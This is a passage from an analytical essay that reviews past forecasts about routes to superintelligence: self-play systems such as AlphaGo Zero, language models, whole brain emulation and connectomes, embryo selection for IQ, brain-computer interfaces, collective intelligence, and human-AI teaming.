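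Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. For each position, its network produced a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win, and a tree search used these to compute better move probabilities. After the game, the training program adjusted the network so that its probabilities were closer to the search's and its estimate was closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on expert games, and that network predicted human moves better but played worse.

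Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of Go knowledge and got a stronger player. Hanson thought this was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge. Go is especially well suited to learning without human knowledge, since the rules fit on a page and a computer can simulate millions of practice games exactly. The results were less clear with more complicated games. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which reached the top league in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, began by imitating human players. OpenAI's system for the game *Dota 2* learned from random play, but its designers had chosen rewards for intermediate achievements and written scripts for some decisions.

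Language models are much better evidence for Hanson's emphasis on human knowledge. Developers trained them on a large part of everything people have published, and they became far more general than any game-playing program. No one has built a comparably general system without human text. Yet Hanson also expected that no single system would leap ahead, because a newcomer would need so much accumulated knowledge. Civilisation took thousands of years to collect that knowledge, but a company can train a model on the written part in a few months. The speed with which one simple network can absorb it is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

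Some recent systems combine both approaches. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a program can check, and it learns from its own successful proofs much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. It trained on about a million problems that people had written and another model had translated into the formal language, and in 2024 it solved three of the six Olympiad problems. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. Both systems went beyond their human examples, but both started from networks trained on human text or code. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that a general AI could be built without such training, is untested.

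### Products, values and uneven ability

In many early scenarios, AI had little effect on ordinary life until shortly before it overtook people. Instead, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot went on sale in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, so companies were earning money from language models while the models still made elementary mistakes. The public could also see how capable AI was becoming, which they couldn't have done if it had been built secretly in a basement.

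A second change is that chatbots now show knowledge of human values. Bostrom warned in 2014 that an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. A modern chatbot asked about this plan will usually explain why nobody would want it. In 2023 the writer Matthew Barnett argued that such answers should make people more optimistic, because getting a machine to recognise what people value had proved much easier than Yudkowsky's circle expected. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a very capable AI to understand human wishes, but feared that it would not care about those wishes. Bostrom had made the same distinction in his book. The chatbots' answers show that knowledge of human values can come early, but they are weak evidence of what a more powerful system would pursue.

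Planning came later than this knowledge. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about a third of them in 2023. It solved almost none when the researchers replaced the ordinary words with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, a change similar to Yudkowsky's random-symbol test for Cyc. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles in 2024 and 53% of the reworded ones.

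This unevenness affects people who use AI at work. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. On a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, those with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Moravec had come closest to foreseeing this. He wrote in 1988 that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He reasoned that perception had evolved for far longer than reasoning, but that does not explain why GPT-3 could answer hard trivia questions and fail at comparing word meanings.

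### Can prediction reach full generality?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because errors build up as they write. If each token has an independent chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, a thousand-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a five-thousand-token answer has less than a 1% chance. The argument is weak because it assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. Reasoning models often detect an error and backtrack, and on many problems they do best when they write thousands of tokens.

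LeCun also thinks that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that trains models on the physical world. Mahoney considered this problem in 2009. He noted that a blind person can learn from others that the sky is blue, and argued that words can teach any knowledge that a conversation can test. He accepted that words cannot teach someone to swim. His argument gives some reason to expect a text predictor to do well at office work, but little reason to expect it to control a robot.

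A model trained to imitate people can surpass them to some extent, despite worries that it never could. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most popular move avoids many of them. The gain disappeared when the training games came from players rated up to 1500, so there is a limit to how much a model can gain by averaging out mistakes.

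Developers of the leading models of 2026 use reinforcement learning as well as text prediction and give the models tools, so it is impossible to tell from these models how far prediction alone would go. If the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September stands, this combination can already exceed the best human work in at least one part of mathematics. Critics can reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Success in running a business or bringing up a child may take years to judge, and nobody can practise the same situation a million times, so developers have less to train on beyond what people have written.

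## What became of brain emulation?

Before 2015, several serious writers thought whole brain emulation might well be the quicker route to machine intelligence, because it seemed possible without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Emulation would obtain human knowledge by copying a brain that already contains it, whereas language models learn it from text people have written.

### The 2008 roadmap

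The main technical plan, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. It divided the work into three steps. In scanning, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them, probably with an electron microscope. In translation, software traces each neuron through the images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimates how each part behaves. In simulation, a computer runs the model with a simulated body and surroundings.

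A simulation of a brain only has to produce the right behaviour, while an emulation has to produce it through the same internal causes as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style, but it will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

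Nobody knew how much detail an emulation would need. An emulator of an old games console reproduces the bits in its memory but ignores the voltages in its transistors. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain also has some scale below which details stop mattering, and accepted that emulation would be infeasible if it doesn't. They listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. Most workshop participants thought the right level was between 4 and 6, which would require imaging at a resolution of 5 nanometres.

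| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Storage (terabytes) | Processing for $1 million: optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Which neurons fire, and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also electric currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 | 2087 |
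| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

The optimistic dates extrapolate the price of supercomputers, and the cautious ones the price of ordinary computers. For a project with $1 billion, the dates are 11 and 19 years earlier, so level 4 would have become affordable in 2008 or 2023. The American supercomputer Frontier, which cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, so the cautious trend was accurate. The level 4 estimate of 10¹⁸ may also be too low, because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per connection at each time step and a thousand time steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. Correcting the estimate would make the dates about four to six years later.

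They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 was detailed enough, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. They were less sure about the parts that had no commercial use. The computer industry would pay for faster processors and research budgets would pay for better microscopes, but hardly anyone outside the field needed to scan whole brains or work out a synapse's strength from an image. They were right to worry, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

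### Which would come first?

In 2008 Hanson projected that brain emulation was about two to six decades away. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that programming an AI directly was many decades off, so he guessed that emulation would arrive first. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first, though Hanson described their disagreement on this point as modest.

Hanson's main interest was what would happen next. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first ems would be too expensive to employ, but engineers would soon find ways to run them several orders of magnitude more cheaply. Companies would then copy the most productive workers as often as they liked. He explained to Gizmodo how competition would set an em's wage, which amounts to

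wage = hardware cost + (training cost / number of trained copies) + incentive to compete

The last term is the extra payment needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. If the hardware costs $2 an hour and training one em as a lawyer costs $500,000, sharing that training among 100,000 copies brings its cost down to $5 per copy over a career, and the wage falls to little more than $2 an hour. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies similar reasoning to many parts of life, including life for ems that run at a thousand times human speed.

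During the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman objected that copies of a few loyal people would share aims and could form a cartel more cohesive than any human organisation. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could make ems a thousand times cheaper to run without understanding how the brain's software works. If they did understand it, he said, they could also upgrade the ems, and the economy would no longer consist of ordinary human minds.

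In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered emulation possible but unlikely in the near future, because several technologies it required did not exist. He also worried that researchers who partly understood the brain might use that knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI before they could emulate a whole brain, and he thought such an AI might be especially unsafe.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were right that AI would come before brain emulation, unless AI now stalls for decades. AI systems already do a good deal of paid intellectual work, and nobody has emulated a mouse brain. Hanson, who expected emulation first, was mistaken mostly about AI, since his range for emulation runs from 2028 to 2068. Emulation appealed to people because it might succeed without a theory of intelligence, but deep learning turned out not to need one either, and it earned money as it developed.

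The wrong prediction should not count much against Hanson, because he thought emulation only somewhat more likely to come first. If that meant 60%, the opposite outcome would surprise him by 1.3 bits, compared with 0.7 bits for someone who gave emulation 40%. His economic forecasts are untested because they depend on emulations existing.

### The worm, the fly and a piece of mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. Forty years later, models based on this diagram can reproduce particular behaviours, such as crawling, but there is still no accepted emulation of the whole animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been working on one since 2011.

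Researchers have enough computing power to simulate the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans, but its wiring diagram doesn't give them all the information they need. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and sometimes not even whether one excites or inhibits the other. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that scientists lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's small neurons. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated the neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that spread beyond the synapses.

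The next complete adult brain took until 2024, when the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton, published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium described a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing roughly 84,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. The data are unusually valuable because, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, measurements of both structure and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare.

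Some more ambitious promises failed, including the neuroscientist Henry Markram's 2009 claim that researchers could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2015, his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped to start, ended in 2023 without producing an emulation of a human brain.

### The emulated flies of 2026

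In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Eon's new contribution was the connection between brain and body, which it had not released.

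Shiu's model treats each neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming signals. In simplified form,

τ · dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + Σ wⱼsⱼ

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value, and τ is the time V takes to leak back to V₀. Each sⱼ is a signal from another neuron, and wⱼ is the strength of that connection. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and a separate AI program predicts from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits the others. The model uses the same constants for every neuron, although real neurons differ greatly, and its connections do not change with experience.

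According to DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), Eon's system passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches food, the program injects current into the matching sensory neurons. For sight, a second model predicts which visual neurons should be active. A few output neurons control the body. Two types steer it, one sets its forward speed, and one extends the mouthpart for feeding. The body has 87 joints, so other software has to turn these few commands into coordinated leg movements.

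Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. But Shiu's published work examined the circuits for feeding and grooming, including which neurons respond to sugar and are needed to start a meal. It is good evidence about those circuits but limited evidence about the rest of a fly's behaviour.

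Realistic movement is even weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that linked the motor neurons in a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's legs. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one. Since worms have no legs, the realism must have come from the training.

In September 2026, researchers at Janelia, Cambridge and Google published a fuller map, the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord). Within days, hobbyists had connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* version's creator admitted that it was overtrained on one song and failed on others.

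Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a stricter test, in which researchers would teach an insect something, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembered the lesson. Eon's fly could not have passed this test, because the model cannot learn and nobody trained the original animal for this purpose. On their scale of success, the fly meets at most part of the criterion for a "functional brain emulation", which requires a substantial range of the species' typical basic activity, and it is far from copying an individual.

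### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 620,000 times as many as the fly connectome published in 2024. Mapping it would take a little over 19 doublings in the number of neurons mapped. Going from the worm in 1986 to the fly in 2024 took about nine doublings over 38 years, and at that pace the human connectome would be finished around 2107. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two data points and mapping has sped up recently, but it shows how much mapping remains.

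According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a Chinese news report, the male fly project took ten years, and people spent 44 person-years correcting the software's tracing errors. That is roughly half an hour of correction for each of the fly's 166,700 neurons.

| | Measured so far | Scaled to a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the tracing | 44 person-years for a male fly | 23 million person-years |
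| Cost of reconstruction | About $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish | $8.6 trillion |
| Image data | About 1.6 petabytes per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 1.9 billion terabytes |

The first two rows are probably too low, since human neurons are longer and have more branches. The third assumes a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and its result is about twice what Sandberg and Bostrom expected for a complete set of images. Reconstruction has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm cost $16,500 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost $1.4 quadrillion. At $100 per neuron, a mouse with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, which a government could afford. Eon said in March that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

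The bottleneck is translation, the second of the three steps. Microscopes can already image small brains at the required resolution, and single graphics processors can run models of an insect's entire nervous system. Simulations with simplified neurons have approached human scale, though memory and the connections between processors still limit them. But correcting the traces takes enormous labour, and even a perfect connectome would reveal little about how its neurons behave. Recording activity helps, but no method has captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Because different settings of a model can reproduce the same recordings, researchers also need to stimulate neurons and see what changes.

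The feasibility claim is still untested. Nothing found since 2008 shows that emulation is impossible, and the mid-century deadline has not passed. The worm is a reason for doubt, though, because its connectome has been complete for forty years and it has still not been emulated, which Sandberg and Bostrom had listed as an early milestone.

### Did neuroscience guide AI?

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that better brain scans would let researchers reverse-engineer the brain region by region and build AI on the same principles. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

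Capable software existed by then, but it did not come from brain scans, so Kurzweil's claim failed as a forecast of where AI's design would come from. The transformer was not modeled on any brain circuit, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything like backpropagation. No leading language model uses a connectome.

Deep learning did draw on older neuroscience. Artificial neurons began in the 1940s as simplified models of real ones. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, and others that respond to such edges across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a 1980 network, an ancestor of the image filters in AlexNet. Later influences are harder to establish. DeepMind's Atari player stored its past moves and trained on them again, which DeepMind compared to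 the hippocampus replaying memories, but Long-Ji Lin had used the same technique in 1992. A defender of Kurzweil could fairly say that the most successful approach to AI started from the brain, but it did so decades before his forecast and without detailed scans.

AI research has sometimes informed neuroscience too. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that artificial networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, even though the networks had not been trained on brain data. Engineers may therefore arrive at some of the brain's solutions without copying them. Emulation research has produced no powerful AI, so Bostrom's fear has not come true in the form he gave it. But people understand neural networks poorly, and that lack of understanding was much of what worried him about brain-inspired designs.

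### Emulation after AI

Many forecasters now expect brain emulation to arrive well after AI. The online FAQ *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median estimate as 2064. In a 2023 talk, summarised in Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson suggested that an age of ems could begin in the next century.

Advanced AI could bring those dates forward. Software already does most of the neuron tracing that people did by hand for the worm. If better AI cut the remaining corrections by a factor of a thousand, the 23 million person-years for a human brain would shrink to 23,000, or 2,300 people working for ten years. Data on how neurons behave is harder to get, because no ethics board would allow researchers to put probes throughout a healthy person's brain. An AI might learn to infer behaviour from structure by studying animals in which both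 are known, as in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, but the animal experiments would take time even if the AI were very fast.

Ems that arrived after human-level AI would also enter a different economy from the one Hanson described. Language models can already be copied and run at different speeds, and their users share the cost of training, so his wage formula also applies to them. An em at level 4 needs at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 50,000 times as many as a language model with 100 billion weights needs to write 100 tokens per second. If such a model could do the same job, an employer would have no economic reason to hire the em until engineers had found most of the savings that Hanson expected.

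## Did enhanced or connected human minds become rivals to AI?

Three of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed in 1993 would enhance the living brain rather than replace it with a copy, as brain emulation would. These routes were computer networks that include their users, closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in human beings, so engineers could build on a working mind without first understanding how it worked.

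Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as a kind of gain in intelligence. In 1993, he thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested further projects, including portable interfaces, software that made a group more effective than its members, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of all and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He gave up his hope that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than AI, partly because amplified people would keep instincts that evolved for competition.

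### Why Bostrom ranked AI first

Bostrom considered the same routes in *Superintelligence* and ranked them differently. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a guide to the book, he thought biological enhancement might produce a weak form of superintelligence, brain-computer interfaces probably would not produce any, and only AI and brain emulation could lead to full superintelligence. Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom thought digital minds had "enormous" advantages because their owners can copy them, edit them and give them more memory.

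In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also wrote that enhanced humans would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. He still favoured enhancement because he wanted more competent people to manage the change.

Not everyone agreed that biology was too slow. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, predicted that people would rewrite their own genetic code and become superintelligent through repeated self-improvement. In *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument and asked whether it still worked. The revised argument is about as sound as the original, but a newly designed person needs some twenty years to grow up before designing anyone else, whereas AI companies now release new models several times a year.

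### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the closest thing to a working method of biological enhancement. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A computer adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score. Researchers estimate those effects from the DNA and test results of large numbers of people. The parents can ask the clinic to implant the embryo with the highest score.

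The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

gain = m(n) × 15 × √(R² / 2)

Here m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because siblings have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. For ten embryos m(n) is 1.54, so a score that predicts 10% of IQ differences gives 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

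| Embryos | 5% predicted | 10% predicted | 16% predicted | 50% predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 18.8 |

Adding embryos soon stops helping much. Going from ten embryos to a hundred requires ten times as many tests but raises the gain by only 63%.

The last column matches the best-known estimate, from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), in which Shulman and Bostrom calculated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their table, reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos. In the formula, that requires a score that predicts half of all IQ differences, while the genetic studies available in 2014 predicted 1 or 2%. The table therefore shows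 what a nearly ideal predictor could do, and people misread it when they quote 11.5 points as the effect of embryo selection. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next fifty years.

Predictors have improved a great deal since then. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, a favourable account of a validation study by the company Herasight, reports a correlation of 0.45 with cognitive ability after correcting for errors in the tests. Without that correction, the score predicts about 16% of the differences between people. The score is less accurate among siblings, because it partly reflects the homes that parents provide, which siblings usually share. Herasight found an effect of about 0.40 between families and 0.36 within them. The within-family figure implies a gain of 1.54 × 15 × 0.36 × √½, or just under 6 points, from selecting among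 ten embryos.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the industry, calculates nearly the same number, but as a maximum. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he puts the within-family accuracy of existing public scores at 4.9% and the limit for such methods at 14%. That limit would give about 6 points for ten embryos. The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether Herasight has come so close to the limit and whether 6 points is worth paying for. Independent researchers would need to test the company's score on siblings to settle the first question.

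Most patients can expect less, because an IVF cycle typically yields about five embryos and some of them fail. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos should have added about 3 points. After he allowed for real egg counts, damage in storage, failed implantations and miscarriages, the expected gain in two groups of patients fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. The expected gain also depends on ancestry. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that knowledge of the relevant gene variants applies mainly to people of European descent, and Herasight's score kept only 64% of its strength among Black Americans.

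An average gain is also a poor guide to the result for any one child. In 2019 Shai Carmi and colleagues tested the scores for height, which are more accurate than those for IQ, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families.

Companies have sold embryo scores anyway. The firms that Turley, Meyer and colleagues (2021) examined sold them mainly for disease risks. By 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were openly offering IQ predictions, and The Wall Street Journal reported prices of about $6,000 and up to $50,000 respectively. Turley and colleagues objected to sales material that compares embryos in the top and bottom fifths of scores, because fewer than 3% of couples with two viable embryos would face that choice. Customers may care less about intelligence than the publicity suggests. In the interview *How Much Can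 Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly, who works for Herasight, explains why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

Shulman and Bostrom were about right that embryo selection could become feasible within five to ten years. But a child selected as an embryo in 2026 will turn twenty in 2046, a year after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. IVF accounts for under 3% of American births, so even if every IVF child gained 5 IQ points, their generation's average would rise by only about 0.13 points. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, and no intelligence explosion followed.

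A much larger change would require iterated embryo selection. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. If each round took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of those rounds could add up to 65 IQ points. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which researchers have done in mice but have not yet done in humans with usable eggs. Nothing so far shows that the biological route cannot work, but it is slow. Bostrom's claim that AI would reach superintelligence first looks likely to hold unless AI progress stalls for decades.

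### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity from neurons and turns it into commands. An implant counts how often nearby neurons fire in each fraction of a second, and a program called a decoder converts those counts into the speed and direction of a cursor. The decoder is trained while the patient imagines particular movements. For speech, the decoder estimates which sounds the patient is trying to make, and a language model picks the most plausible words.

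Few people have an implanted brain-computer interface. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, operated on its first patient in January 2024 and reported 21 participants two years later. All other groups combined had implanted such devices in fewer than a hundred people in earlier trials. Nearly all the recipients were paralysed or had lost the ability to speak.

Engineers measure cursor control by asking a patient to click a target square in a grid. In a grid of 900 squares, each correct choice carries nearly 10 bits, so a patient who makes 48 more correct choices than mistakes each minute communicates about 8 bits per second. Neuralink's first patient reached 8, while the company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

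Speech decoders have helped patients even more. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant let him speak through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct. That is about 3 bits per second, assuming six characters a word, including the space, and Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character for English. The two rates are not directly comparable, since English is predictable and the target squares are not. Vinge wrote in 1993 that 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, but implants have proved valuable at a tenth of that rate or less.

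These results are a great help to people who cannot move, but a healthy person would gain nothing from them. Bostrom predicted this in 2014, arguing that people can get nearly everything an implant offers from a screen and a keyboard, without surgery, because the retina already sends about ten million bits per second to a large area of the brain specialised in interpreting them. He also cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than others on tests of verbal fluency and memory. Patients with severe disabilities may accept such risks, but healthy people have little reason to.

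Faster hardware might not help much either. The brain-implant company Paradromics discusses an argument by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, however much their senses take in. If so, thinking is the bottleneck, and most of the capacity of a faster connection to a computer would go unused. Bostrom had made a similar point. An enhanced person would need extra machinery to understand the extra data, but a device that could do most of the brain's understanding would already be a human-level AI, and its makers could leave the person out.

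Defenders of interfaces reply that treatments will gradually turn into enhancements as surgery becomes safer and software improves. AI is already helping with the software. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI and brain implants, a decoder trained on many patients' recordings might cut the time needed to adjust it to a new patient from hours to minutes. But such improvements mainly make implants easier to use. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the hope of keeping up with AI this way to building cyborg horses shortly before the first mass-market car. Interfaces have so far failed to produce superhuman intelligence, and Bostrom's reasons for expecting this have held up.

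### Networks of people

The internet made groups of people more capable. Volunteers have written more than seven million articles for the English Wikipedia, far more than any one person could write or even read. Thousands of programmers, many of them paid by competing companies, maintain the Linux operating system, which has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 2017. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited his blog's readers to look for a new proof of a difficult theorem. In 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 comments and largely solved the problem.

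Connected groups outperform individuals when they can divide a task into parts or when one member happens to know something the others need. They do less well when the task needs one coherent line of thought. In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several young experts. Kasparov won, but they made the game very hard for him.

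Prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted since the late 1980s, combine opinions more systematically. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price estimates the event's probability. These markets often forecast well, but so do simpler methods. In a large tournament funded by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that carefully weighted averages of forecasters' stated probabilities were slightly more accurate than a market. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters as a group were still more accurate than the best language model it had tested. Based on its trend line, the models would catch up in about a year.

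None of these networks became superintelligent. In a passage collected at organism.earth, Bostrom called it "at least conceivable" that the internet could one day become a unified intellect, but he pictured this happening when somebody added a last missing ingredient, in effect an AI program. What happened is closer to Bostrom's version than to Vinge's. Developers trained language models on Wikipedia and other public writing, using computers that run Linux, so the network of people supplied much of what the AI companies needed. Vinge had suggested that the internet might reach the singularity before anything else. That suggestion has failed, although he offered it only as a possibility.

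### Does a person add anything to an AI?

The human-computer chess teams that Vinge had proposed succeeded for a time. Kasparov helped to organise the first such match between leading players in 1998. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an open tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because they were better at deciding which program to consult and when. For several years people cited the result as proof that a human and a machine together would beat either alone. Chess programs then improved so much that most experts now doubt that a person can add anything in a game played at normal speed.

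The same thing could happen in other work, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an AI answers correctly with probability a, and a person reviews each answer. The person corrects a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Together they are correct with probability

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

They beat the AI alone only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). When the AI is right half the time, the reviewer only has to correct mistakes at a higher rate than they spoil good answers. When it is right 90% of the time, the first rate must be more than nine times the second, and at 99%, more than 99 times. So as the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same will go from improving its results to making them worse.

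Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They also did better at creating text, images and other content than at making decisions. Most of the experiments used systems older than ChatGPT.

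Later studies with language models found larger gaps between the AI alone and people using it. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those with their usual reference works 74%, and GPT-4 alone about 90%. In a study published in early 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 members of the British public what might be wrong with an imaginary patient. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many users left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply.

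Both comparisons favour the AI somewhat, because the researchers gave it a complete, tidy description of the case. In a clinic, somebody has to examine the patient and notice what matters. People also contribute much more to long projects, where an AI working alone may get stuck and deliver nothing usable. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on real freelance projects in October 2025, and the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. A competent freelancer using the same agent would easily have done better. The top success rate has risen since, and the freelancer's advantage should shrink as it rises.

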